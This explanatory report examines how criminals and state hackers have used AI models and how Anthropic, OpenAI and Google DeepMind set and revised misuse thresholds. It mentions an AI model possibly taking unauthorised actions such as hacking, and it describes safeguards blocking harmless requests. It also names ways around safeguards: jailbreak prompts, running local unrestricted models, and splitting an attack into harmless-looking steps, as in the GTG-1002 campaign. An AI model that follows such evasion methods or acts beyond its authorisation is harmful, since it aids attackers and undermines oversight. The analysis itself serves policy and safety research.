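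Evidence from criminal forums suggests that AI often doesn't make up for a beginner's lack of skill. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, collected 97,895 AI-related forum threads from November 2022 to December 2025 and read 3,203 of them closely. People who could already program said that AI saved them time. Beginners struggled because they could not tell which part of the code was broken or what to ask for next, and newer threads up to July 2026 contain many of the same complaints. General-purpose models may therefore do more to expand what competent attackers can do than to make novices competent. If so, threats are most likely to skip a stage when competent people lacked only one or two of the necessary skills.

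### Old methods that still pay

Attackers who target many ordinary computers at once tend to keep their exploits for years. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (2021), Allodi, Massacci and Williams compared pairs of attacks on similar machines, using records from more than a million computers running Symantec's security software. When the attacks were less than about 800 days apart, the later one was more likely to use the same flaw as the earlier one than a different flaw. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) also reports that attackers reused the same exploits for almost two years, and that exploit kits on black markets contained only three or four exploits each.

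Writing a new exploit takes a lot of work, while reusing an old one takes almost none. Allodi and his co-authors model an attacker who waits to write a new exploit until so many owners have fixed the old flaw that attacking it is no longer profitable. The wait is longer if the new exploit is hard to write or would reach few additional machines.

The computer records date from 2013 or earlier, so 800 days may no longer be a good estimate. The much shorter delays in recent data don't prove that the estimate is outdated, because attackers may ignore nearly all new flaws and still be quick to use the few they want.

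AI could change this behaviour by making exploits cheaper. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) uses a simple formula for the value of an attack:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit

Suppose an exploit costs $100,000 and each victim brings in $10. The attacker needs 10,000 victims to break even, so they choose a flaw in very common software. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, they need only 100 victims, and obscure programs that were previously ignored become worth attacking. In the model from Allodi and colleagues, attackers also lose their reason to wait as the cost of a new exploit approaches zero. Attackers' habits could therefore last for years and then change soon after exploit-writing becomes cheap.

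As of mid-2026, most of the criminals on the forums had not changed much. Hughes and colleagues found that they still preferred ready-made scripts, bought or free. Up to the end of 2025, the researchers saw no credible account of anyone using a language model to find a new flaw. In January 2026, forum members began using Claude for coding in large numbers, but overwhelmingly for the ordinary programming that any business needs, legal or not.

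### How a new method spreads among criminals

Slow adoption can also be the normal start of a new method's spread. In the theory of diffusion of innovations, developed by the sociologist Everett Rogers in the 1960s, people first hear about a new method, then form an opinion, decide whether to adopt it, put it to use, and finally confirm or reverse their decision. The first 2.5% of a population to adopt it are the innovators, and the next 13.5% are the early adopters. Most other people follow once they have seen the results. Total adoption follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at first, so a method that is about to spread quickly can look stalled.

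In *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) applied this theory to criminal forums. They searched the collection of Flare Systems, a security company where one of them works, for discussions of AI and its malicious uses between January and July 2025. The search returned 12,707 threads, of which they kept 163. These contained 2,264 messages from 1,661 people on 21 forums, and the researchers sorted the contents into themes by hand.

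They concluded that criminals' use of AI was still at the stage of "experimental curiosity". The most common theme, at 24.4% of the coded passages, was how to misuse mainstream products such as ChatGPT, and about half of those passages concerned ways around safety features. Another 17.6% expressed doubts or fears. Forum members mentioned 27 AI products made for criminals, but 21 of them only once or twice. Experienced members dismissed several as scams or as ordinary chatbots with a prompt that switched off the restrictions. They were more hopeful about using AI for fraud than for writing malware.

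Members also worried that AI companies would report them to the police, and that a criminal AI service might steal whatever they typed into it. Diffusion research has classically studied people such as farmers deciding whether to try a new seed, who don't usually face anyone trying to sabotage their choice. Dupont and colleagues therefore propose adding "change retardants" to diffusion theory, meaning things that discourage or delay adoption, such as rumours, fear of arrest and well-publicised failures. They suggest that the police could create some of these deliberately, for example by flooding the market with fake products.

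The researchers excluded threads about AI-generated pornography, one of the most established harmful uses, so their conclusion doesn't cover all crime. It also went out of date quickly, because mass adoption of Claude for coding began less than six months after the study period ended. Anthropic detected GTG-1002 about six weeks after the period ended, but the group's operators worked for a state and had no need to ask for advice on a criminal forum.

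### Where the hard step is

One hard step can hold up an attack however much the other steps improve. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, describe a method that Google DeepMind developed for finding such bottlenecks:

1. The researchers examined more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven common types of attack, including phishing, malware and attacks through unknown flaws.
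2. They divided attacks into seven phases. Ten security experts at Google estimated what each phase of 13 major past attacks would cost to repeat without AI.
3. They counted a phase as a bottleneck if it needed at least 10% of an attack's total resources.
4. They tested an AI model on 50 hacking challenges that required the skills used in the bottlenecks.

| Phase | Example of attempted AI use | Bottleneck in how many of 13 attacks | Average share of cost |
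|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researching a target's systems | 7 | 19.2% |
| Weaponization (preparing malware and other tools) | Adding encryption to malware | 9 | 35.9% |
| Delivery | Making fake business emails more persuasive | 4 | 8.3% |
| Exploitation | Asking how to break into routers | 4 | 9.8% |
| Installation | Installing an Outlook add-in unnoticed | 2 | 3.2% |
| Command and control | Reading a computer's event log remotely | 3 | 6.4% |
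| Actions on objectives | Finding sensitive documents in large collections | 5 | 17.6% |

Attackers tried to use AI in every phase, though the records show what they asked for, not whether it helped. More than half the cost of an average attack came from the two phases before the attacker touches the victim's systems. The last phase's share of the cost depends heavily on the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign and falls to 11% without it.

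These shares show how a test of one skill can mislead. If AI made exploitation free, an average attack would still cost 90% as much as before. Halving the cost of every phase would halve the cost of the attack, although no single test result would look dramatic. A general-purpose model is more likely to lower costs across all phases than to make one phase free.

The experts behind the estimates imagined a typical Google security specialist doing the work, so a phase that looks easy in the table could still stop a beginner. They also studied famous attacks, such as the one on Ukraine's power grid in 2015, and ordinary crime may have other bottlenecks. Hughes and colleagues argue that many criminal businesses struggle less with hacking than with dull work such as running servers, dealing with customers and turning stolen goods into cash.

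Google's test used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of the 50 challenges. It succeeded in 40% of those about avoiding detection and 30% of those about developing malware, but only 6% about exploiting flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that evaluators were paying too much attention to exploitation and too little to evasion. These scores are out of date because newer models are far better at exploitation. The cost estimates should stay useful for longer, because they describe attacks without AI.

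In biology the step that written tests missed was practical laboratory work, where AI gave novices no clear advantage.

### Did cyber evaluations miss the real risk?

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that this problem affects the whole field. A risk assessment normally covers what could go wrong, how often it will happen and how bad it would be. A hacking test covers the first and part of the second. It doesn't show how much harm attackers would do or whether they will adopt the model, which depends on whether it saves them money, lets them reach more victims, needs little skill and helps them avoid detection.

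Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. The FBI saw no notable rise in phishing reports in 2023, even though ChatGPT had come out in November 2022 and chatbots can write fluent emails for almost nothing. An industry group's count rose gradually until March 2023 and then fell suddenly, which the group attributes to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away internet domain names. The supply of domain names apparently limited phishing more than the work of writing emails did. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite Cormac Herley's argument that better writing would not help some scammers, who write implausible emails on purpose because anyone who replies is likely to be easy to fool.

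Lukošiūtė and Swanda give an older example of research that ran ahead of real attacks. A paper that first appeared in 2013 showed that tiny, carefully calculated changes to an image can make an AI system misidentify it. Other researchers have cited the paper more than 18,000 times, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case of a criminal using this technique to cause harm. People who want to fool a camera usually do something simpler, such as wearing a mask.

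Lukošiūtė and Swanda applied their approach by asking three chatbots 100 questions that a working hacker might ask, worded to avoid sounding malicious. The chatbots answered at least 90% of them, and between 33% and 55% of the answers were correct. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate because the answers mostly sped up known methods for people who already had some skill.

Events since then have supported their reasoning more than their rating. The forum studies found that adoption did depend on cost, trust and convenience. Known exploitation of software flaws also grew more slowly in 2026 than the number of published flaws.

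But the rating covered only chatbots that answer questions, and attackers soon moved on to agents. Guru and colleagues found that 80% of their banned accounts had misused the coding agent Claude Code. Lukošiūtė and Swanda thought attack agents still took "immense skill to build", and warned that more attackers might adopt them if building them became easier. It did within the year, when GTG-1002's operators combined Claude Code with ordinary hacking tools.

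They also discuss an objection to their own view. A capability can suddenly become useful to attackers, so broad testing gives an early warning even when nobody is using the capability. The rapid move to agents makes this objection stronger than they allowed. Evidence that criminals aren't using a capability is valuable, but it can go out of date as fast as a test score.

### Defences that slow attackers down

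Safeguards on mainstream models have made misuse harder. Hughes and colleagues, who are sceptical of many claims about AI and crime, call the evidence for this compelling. By late 2024, forum members were complaining that a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's restrictions) often stopped working within days. Many turned to models they could run on their own computers. No company can update the restrictions on those copies, but users found them slower and much less capable.

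Safeguards work best against people who reveal what they want. The chatbots that Lukošiūtė and Swanda tested refused far more often when users revealed their purpose than when they worded a similar request neutrally. A skilled attacker can divide a job into harmless-looking steps, as GTG-1002's operators did, while a beginner may not know what the steps are. Protection also depends on how far freely downloadable models lag behind the best commercial ones. If the lag is a year, a safeguard on a new model may give defenders roughly a year.

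Other defences have nothing to do with AI. The closure of Freenom seems to have reduced phishing more than any chatbot increased it, at least in the industry group's count. A forecaster who tracked only AI models would have missed this larger influence on phishing that year.

### Use that nobody sees

Some threats seem delayed only because the record is incomplete. Dupont and colleagues warn that successful criminals have good reasons to keep their best methods secret, and that some forum members are undercover analysts. But Hughes and colleagues note that forums are also marketplaces, and they think somebody would have been selling the method if AI had given criminals large and repeatable gains.

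Deepfake fraud is a useful test of this argument because other records show that it happened. The Hong Kong theft by fake video meeting took place in January 2024, but Hughes and colleagues found no real discussion of successful commercial fraud of this kind in forum threads up to December 2025. They suspect that more professional groups carry it out. A lack of forum discussion is therefore fairly good evidence that beginners and small-time criminals aren't using a capability, but poor evidence that organised gangs and states aren't.

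Company records have a different gap. The 832 accounts were only those Anthropic had enough detail about, and an attacker who runs a downloaded model on a private computer leaves no record with any AI company. As downloadable models improve, more attackers may switch to them, and a company could then record a fall in misuse even if the total had not fallen.

### Which delays are likely to last?

A delay is most likely to last when the attacker needs something that software can't supply. A fraudster still needs a bank account to receive the money, and someone who wants to make a virus still needs materials, equipment and time in a laboratory. These obstacles can weaken, but usually because of a change that outsiders can observe, such as the arrival of cheap commercial drones.

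Delays that depend on cost or missing knowledge can end much faster. Once one person packages a method so that others can run it, attackers who were content with their old tools have a reason to switch, and copying the software is free. A better general-purpose model can also lower several obstacles on the day it is released. The speed of these changes is the main reason not to assume that criminals will keep adopting AI hacking slowly.

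Safeguards can delay a threat for as long as companies maintain them and downloadable models remain clearly worse, but a single release of a strong model without restrictions could undo much of their effect at once. If a threat only seemed delayed because attacks went unreported, it will appear to emerge when an investigator publishes, although the attacks may have started years before.

Several obstacles often operate together, so removing one may have no visible effect. If a biological attack needs both good advice and hands-on skill, better advice alone will produce few successes. It still matters, because an improvement in skill would then have a much larger effect. A forecaster can track each obstacle separately instead of waiting for the first attack. For fake nude images, Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking the price of the services that make them, which should fall if safeguards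 are failing. In 2023, a forum seller offered such images at a dollar each.

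## What happened when AI models reached the companies' written thresholds?

Anthropic and OpenAI began applying stronger safeguards against biological misuse in mid-2025, although neither was sure that its model had crossed the company's threshold. No AI-assisted biological attack is publicly known from before or since. In September 2025, however, spies used Claude to do most of the work in a cyber-espionage campaign, five months before OpenAI first treated a model as having reached its cyberattack threshold. Anthropic's main safety policy had no threshold for cyberattacks.

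Twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic's case is especially useful because the company has publicly explained how unsure it was and why it kept revising its policy.

### The first decisions

The three companies word their first biology thresholds similarly. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the threshold is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. A model reaches the High level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework if it gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating known biological or chemical threats. A model reaches Google DeepMind's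 threshold if its help would let people with low or moderate resources cause additional harm on a severe scale.

OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, so help that a novice could also get from a rival's chatbot still counts toward the threshold, making it easier to cross.

For hacking, a model reaches OpenAI's High level if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of important software flaws. Google DeepMind's threshold is again additional harm on a severe scale, this time through high-impact cyberattacks. These definitions come from OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, the versions that the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares.

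| Company and area | First decision | How sure the company was | Real misuse known by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, cyber | By June 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an alert level below the threshold | Judged that the model had not crossed the threshold itself | Phishing and research on targets |
| Anthropic, biology | May 2025: released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards for this threshold | Had not determined that the model needed them | No known attack |
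| OpenAI, biology | July 2025: treated ChatGPT agent as High | Had no definitive evidence and acted as a precaution | No known attack |
| Google DeepMind, biology | August 2025: Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached an alert level below the threshold | Was still testing for the threshold itself | No known attack |
| OpenAI, cyber | February 2026: treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High | Had no definitive evidence and acted as a precaution | A largely automated spying campaign |
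| Anthropic, cyber | April 2026: restricted Claude Mythos Preview | Had no written threshold to apply | A largely automated spying campaign |

Google DeepMind's alert level means a model may reach the threshold soon, so the company tests more closely and prepares safeguards. In November 2025, the company judged that Gemini 3 Pro had crossed neither of the two thresholds.

In all three cases where a company applied the safeguards for a written misuse threshold, it did so as a precaution, so none of these decisions shows that a model had the ability the threshold describes.

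The wording of OpenAI's cyber threshold may explain why the first serious misuse came before a model reached it. In GTG-1002, the 2025 espionage campaign, people still approved the main steps, so the AI did not automate the whole operation. A model below the threshold could still save skilled attackers most of their labour. Criminals and a lone activist have since used similar methods.

### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

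Under Anthropic's earlier policy, each AI Safety Level (ASL) was a set of safeguards, and a model that crossed a capability threshold needed the next set. Until May 2025, all of the company's models were at ASL-2, which includes training them to refuse dangerous requests.

Under Version 2.2, Anthropic had to treat a new model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. In February 2025, Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need ASL-3. Three months later, it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having decided whether the model required it. *Activating ASL3 protections* says Anthropic might remove the safeguards if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

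ASL-3 is meant to prevent misuse of the model and theft of its weights. To prevent misuse, separate AI systems called classifiers check what users write and what the model answers, and block a narrow range of material about weapons. To prevent theft, Anthropic uses more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. The weights are very large, so a thief would need a long time to copy them out under this limit, and staff might notice.

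Because of the burden of proof, May 2025 is the date when Anthropic stopped trying to rule the ability out. The date when a model actually gained it could be much later. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 still described it as "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes this threshold. The evidence was mixed:

- The model scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, far above the experts' average.
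- It scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long tasks about designing ways to obtain a pathogen. Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable.
- In a test of designing DNA fragments that get past the screening of companies that sell DNA, it met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic doubts that this test is a good guide to what would work in a laboratory.

Anthropic concluded that the model "may" cross the threshold. It also says that once the relevant safeguards are in place, it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold. That is a sensible use of its staff, but outsiders may never learn when the model crossed the threshold, so they may be unable to judge whether the threshold was a good predictor.

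The decision also left some uses of the models unprotected. The classifiers did not run on contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 because so many had stopped harmless requests. It continued to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could also help an attacker.

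### Who predicted the crossings?

The companies made fairly accurate forecasts. In July 2023, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that there was a substantial risk that AI could supply all the missing steps in a biological attack within two to three years. Anthropic applied ASL-3 after 22 months. When it released Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic saw a "very real possibility" that models in the near future would need stronger safeguards, and it applied them to the next one. OpenAI wrote in February 2025 that its models were on the cusp of helping novices create known biological threats, and five months later it treated a model as High.

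Outside experts did worse on a related question. Most of those surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected AI to match top virologists on a written test about five years later than it did.

The comparison favors the companies because they had seen their unreleased models, forecast months ahead instead of years, and decided for themselves whether their forecasts had come true. A precautionary rule makes such a forecast even easier to fulfil, because the company only has to become unsure whether its model has reached the threshold. Amodei's warning was about what attackers could do. Judged that way, it remains unresolved because the laboratory trial with novices was inconclusive.

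### Why Anthropic gave up its ladder

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the ladder with a quite different policy, Version 3.0. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had found pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. The company had supported a large laboratory trial to resolve this, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are already available by the time such a trial ends.

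Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. This mostly didn't happen, partly because a company that is unsure whether its own model is dangerous will struggle to convince others. Anthropic also thought that some of the safeguards required at higher thresholds, such as protection against theft by the most capable states, might be impossible for one company to achieve.

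The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards, but protecting model weights against state-backed thieves became a recommendation. The company also no longer implies that it will stop developing or releasing models if it can't keep the risk acceptable. In exchange, it promised regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals.

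Most of the changes that bear on thresholds appear in the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026):

| Date | Version | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Replaced fixed tests with a duty to show that a model is far enough below each threshold |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes with moderate resources |
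| 14 May 2025 | 2.2 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 must stop |
| 24 February 2026 | 3.0 | Replaced the ladder and removed the references to cyber operations |
| 26 May 2026 | 3.3 | Reworded the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
| 8 July 2026 | 3.4 | Clarified when faster AI research counts as crossing a threshold |

Two of these revisions took effect just before releases they affected. Version 2.2 came eight days before Claude Opus 4, and Version 3.3 came two weeks before Claude Mythos 5. Critics noticed the Version 2.2 change at the time, for example in the May 2025 post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. Anthropic said it made that change because a biological attacker was more likely to get help by tricking the model than by stealing it, and because few employees could steal it anyway.

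The timing of the wording changes may be innocent, since people often discover that a definition is unclear only when they have to apply it to a real case. But the effect is the same as changing the terms of a forecast shortly before grading it, and outsiders can't tell whether the old wording would have led to a different result.

### Hacking without a threshold

Version 2.2 had listed cyber operations as a capability that needed investigation. The concerns included finding chains of previously unknown flaws, writing complex malware and running large intrusions that are hard to detect. Anthropic did not set a threshold because it thought the right level was unclear and the same abilities might help defenders. It planned to decide later and to consider "tiered access controls or phased deployments" for models that were good at hacking.

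Version 3.0 dropped that passage. Within two months, Anthropic used the kind of tiered access the passage had described, restricting Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability.

The complete table in Version 3.4 has four thresholds, none of which covers hacking: known chemical and biological weapons, novel chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage important work, and automated research. "Weapons development" appears as an example under automated research, but Anthropic tests only for automated AI research under that threshold.

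In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, note that Anthropic did not explain the omission. They suggest the company may have come to think that cyberattacks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The policy is limited to the most extreme harms, and GTG-1002, with its handful of confirmed intrusions, was far below that level.

Anthropic does treat hacking as a catastrophic risk elsewhere. Its separate framework for complying with a Californian law covers offensive hacking. In June 2026 the company proposed that governments should be able to block dangerous models, and it listed large-scale discovery of software flaws among four catastrophic risks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The September system card also has a long chapter on hacking, outside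 the part about the policy's thresholds. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1, the public version of that model, stronger restrictions because its hacking ability had grown, and accepted that they would block some harmless requests.

Anthropic acted even though its main policy had no threshold, but the lack of one made the action harder to predict and check. Outsiders could not have worked out from Version 3.0 what level of hacking ability would lead Anthropic to hold a model back, and they cannot say whether Mythos Preview was the first model that should have met such a threshold.

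### Has a model crossed the threshold for novel weapons?

Anthropic's second biology threshold concerns weapons that nobody has made before, with effects at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Under Version 2.2, a model crossed it if it could "substantially uplift" state weapons programmes that had moderate resources and expert teams. Since May 2026, a model has had to be able to help a well-funded team complete a project, from design to use, that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world.

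Soon after the wording changed, in June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the new threshold. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers. That description sounds close to the 2025 threshold, though it also covers attackers that aren't states and help that doesn't lead to a new weapon. Someone applying the old wording could still reasonably have decided that the model had crossed the threshold.

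Under Version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to treat an unclear case as crossing the threshold. Version 3.4 has no such rule, only a promise to discuss whether Anthropic believes a crossing has happened. The company restricted the model's help with sensitive biology anyway. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic added protections for both the threshold it treated as crossed and the one it did not.

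The September evidence on Mythos 5.1 could also be read in more than one way. Experts rated the help they got on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could give. The biologists' median rating was 2, and no expert has yet given any Claude model a 4. In another exercise, five biologists with PhDs each worked with a specialist in using AI models. Each team had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams had experts in plant disease and three did not, but the graders could not reliably tell the expert teams from the generalist ones. One generalist team outscored an expert team on every measure.

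That result suggests that the model can replace some expertise. Anthropic gave more weight to its weaknesses: it rarely had new ideas, judged strategy poorly and made errors that only an expert would catch. The expert teams in the exercise were not world-leading specialists either, so matching them would not meet the threshold. But five teams are very few. If one team in 20 could do something extraordinary with the model, the chance of seeing no such result among five teams would be:

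0.95⁵ = 77%

An attacker needs only one team to succeed, so even a rare success matters, and an exercise of this size could easily miss one. Automated tests can be repeated far more often, but *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that the most recent one for this threshold was from 28 May, three months before the release.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the new system card. None of the research plans that people wrote with Anthropic's models had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. However, graders estimated that reproducing the plans made with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for those made with Claude Opus 5.5.

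Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have changed its mind. The scores rise a little with each model, and the company decides whether they are high enough. He thinks this usually leads to good decisions. But he expects that somebody will eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses and cause a sudden jump, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

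His worry is plausible because such a jump would not require a new model. Better ways to organise several AI agents, or to check a model's ideas, could make a released model much more useful. GTG-1002 is a precedent from hacking, since its operators made an existing model more dangerous by building software around it.

### The cost of saying yes

Williams and Freund describe Anthropic's incentives as one of the arguments for replacing the old ladder of thresholds. Anthropic graded its own models, and reaching a higher threshold would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare that a model had reached one.

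A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose the company puts the probability that its model has crossed at p. Declaring a crossing costs C, and failing to declare a real one would eventually cost the company L, through lawsuits or lost trust. Declaring is worthwhile for the company if:

p × L > C, or p > C / L

If the safeguards cost $10 million and the company's loss would be $200 million, the company should declare a crossing at any probability above 5%. If the threshold instead requires a pause that costs $150 million, the company should declare a crossing only above 75%, even though the evidence about the model is the same. The public would also bear most of the harm from a biological attack, so if the total loss were $2 billion, the pause would be justified for society at any probability above 7.5%.

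Anthropic's record fits this pattern. It applied ASL-3 because it was unsure whether the safeguards were needed, and later described their cost as reasonable. It rewrote the policy before it reached the more expensive levels. One company's record doesn't prove the motive, though, and Anthropic could have been right that the higher levels were badly defined.

Williams and Freund prefer what Anthropic did, which was to drop its implied promise to pause openly and publish more about the risks, to two alternatives. Anthropic could have honoured the promise and fallen behind its rivals. Or it could have used an escape clause that let it lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them, which would have given it a reason to argue that its own models added little risk, even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund's first reaction to the change was rather negative, and they still think it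 makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the extra openness.

Under the new policy, Anthropic would face a lighter burden if it admitted that a model can help design novel weapons. It would have to cover more kinds of requests with safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise governments on them. It had already widened its biology safeguards for Mythos 5. Its judgement on Mythos 5.2 is therefore somewhat easier to believe than it would have been under the old policy, although declaring that a model had crossed the threshold could still bring bad publicity or new regulation.

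The incentive remains strongest for automated AI research, where crossing the threshold can oblige Anthropic to delay its models or get an outside review. One way to cross it is for AI to double the pace of progress. In early November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. This estimate can't be compared directly with the threshold, because faster research doesn't necessarily produce equally faster progress. Mowshowitz strongly disagrees with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. In July, Anthropic had clarified that a constant overall pace would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. That definition may be right, but Anthropic wrote it and has the most to lose from a crossing.

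### The six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic was holding back its newest model for six more weeks. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), the company did so because, without better safeguards, criminals were more likely to misuse the model and the model was more likely to take unauthorised actions such as hacking. Anthropic had found that its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for a model this capable. It also limited its employees' use of the model, and Amodei said the delay could continue if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

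No written threshold clearly required this. Version 3.4 commits Anthropic to delays in two situations after a model crosses the threshold for automated research. Either Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors, or every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it is safe. Johnson's account of Amodei's essay mentions no such crossing. The policy also promises classifiers at least as robust as the first ones for biology, but Amodei said more capable models need a higher standard. The closest match is the policy's statement that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

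Nine months after Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause, it voluntarily paused for six weeks. This is weak evidence against the fear that the company would release whatever it built. But a six-week delay is a much smaller sacrifice than an open-ended one, and Amodei suggested that Anthropic would not hold back while its competitors overtook it. He favours a law that would let a federal body decide when developers must pause training.

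## What kind of threshold policy does this record support?

No single kind of threshold would have worked for hacking, biology and fraud alike. A company that waited for proof of harm would have had no safeguards ready for GTG-1002, the 2025 espionage campaign in which Claude did most of the work. Acting on every high test score, however, would have restricted many harmless biologists. The record best supports a mixed policy, in which light safeguards start early on weak evidence and severe restrictions, such as long delays, need stronger evidence. Companies also need to adjust quickly when investigators find a kind of misuse that no test predicted.

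### How sure does a company need to be?

How much evidence a company needs before applying safeguards depends on the loss from applying them unnecessarily and the loss from omitting them when they are needed. As in the calculation of Anthropic's incentives, safeguards are worthwhile when p, the chance that the model has passed the threshold, exceeds their cost divided by the loss they prevent. If they cost 1 unit and an unprotected release past the threshold would cause society a loss of 20 units, the company should apply them when p is above 5%.

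A company that raises an alarm when the chance of serious danger is exactly 5% should expect 19 of every 20 alarms to be false. Even if its estimates are perfect, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that all 20 will be false. A run of false alarms is therefore compatible with a sensible policy, as long as the company describes each one as a small chance of serious danger. If it announces that the danger has arrived, people will have good reason to trust it less next time.

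Safeguards also cost more than the price of running them. Filters block some legitimate research whether or not the alarm is true, and a false alarm uses up credibility that the company may need later. Let C be the full cost of the safeguards, including blocked research, L the loss they prevent and F the extra cost of a false alarm. The rule then becomes:

p × L > C + (1 − p) × F, or p > (C + F) / (L + F)

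| Assumptions | Act if the chance is above |
|---|---|
| Safeguards cost 1 and prevent a loss of 20 | 5% |
| Blocked research raises the cost of safeguards to 2 | 10% |
| Blocked research raises the cost to 2, and a false alarm costs another 3 in credibility | 22% |
| Safeguards cost 1 but prevent only half of the loss | 10% |
| The safeguard is a long delay that costs 10 | 50% |
| Safeguards cost 1 and prevent a loss of 200 | 0.5% |

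The loss is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, because a model can pass a threshold without helping anyone commit a serious attack. If an attack would cause a loss of 2,000 units and an unprotected release has a 1% chance of leading to one, the expected loss is 20. Someone who puts that chance at 0.1% gets an expected loss of 2, and should add the safeguards only if p is above 50%. Two people who agree about what a model can do can therefore still disagree about whether to restrict it.

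### Should companies wait for proof of harm?

People who want safeguards in place before there is proof argue that the proof may come too late. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that overlooking a model that helps an attacker past a catastrophic threshold is worse than raising a false alarm. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, points out that once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer update the model's filters, monitor its use or withdraw it. A company that waits for the results of a trial like the one with 153 novices will also always be deciding about an old model.

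People who would rather wait before adding restrictions can also cite the record. The highest estimates of biological terrorism proved too high, and OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse after it released the GPT-2 model it had first withheld. They want companies to measure uplift first, because a year without misuse can't show whether a precaution was needed, and the precaution burdens legitimate researchers in the meantime.

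The case for waiting for evidence is stronger in hacking than in biology. Hacking incidents are frequent and usually do limited damage, so a company can learn from them if it controls access to the model and can change its safeguards within days. In biology, decades can pass without a useful observation, and the first clear evidence might be an epidemic. That risk justifies cheap filters on a narrow range of requests, but the record of absent attacks and failed programmes gives little support to very expensive measures based only on a written test.

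### How the main designs would have done

The table compares five designs on two cases from 2025. In the hacking case the threat arrived early, and in the biology case models did well on tests but did not clearly help novices in a laboratory.

| What triggers safeguards | AI-led hacking | Biology help for novices | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score with a safety margin | Late, as OpenAI worded its threshold | Early, before anyone had shown a need | High scores may not mean practical help |
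| Measured uplift | No trigger, because nobody had run a trial | No trigger, because the trial was inconclusive | Slow, and imprecise unless the trial is very large |
| Estimated risk | Possible, if the estimate had allowed for AI agents | Depends on disputed estimates | Errors multiply |
| Observed misuse | After the first victims | No trigger | Too late if the first attack is a catastrophe |
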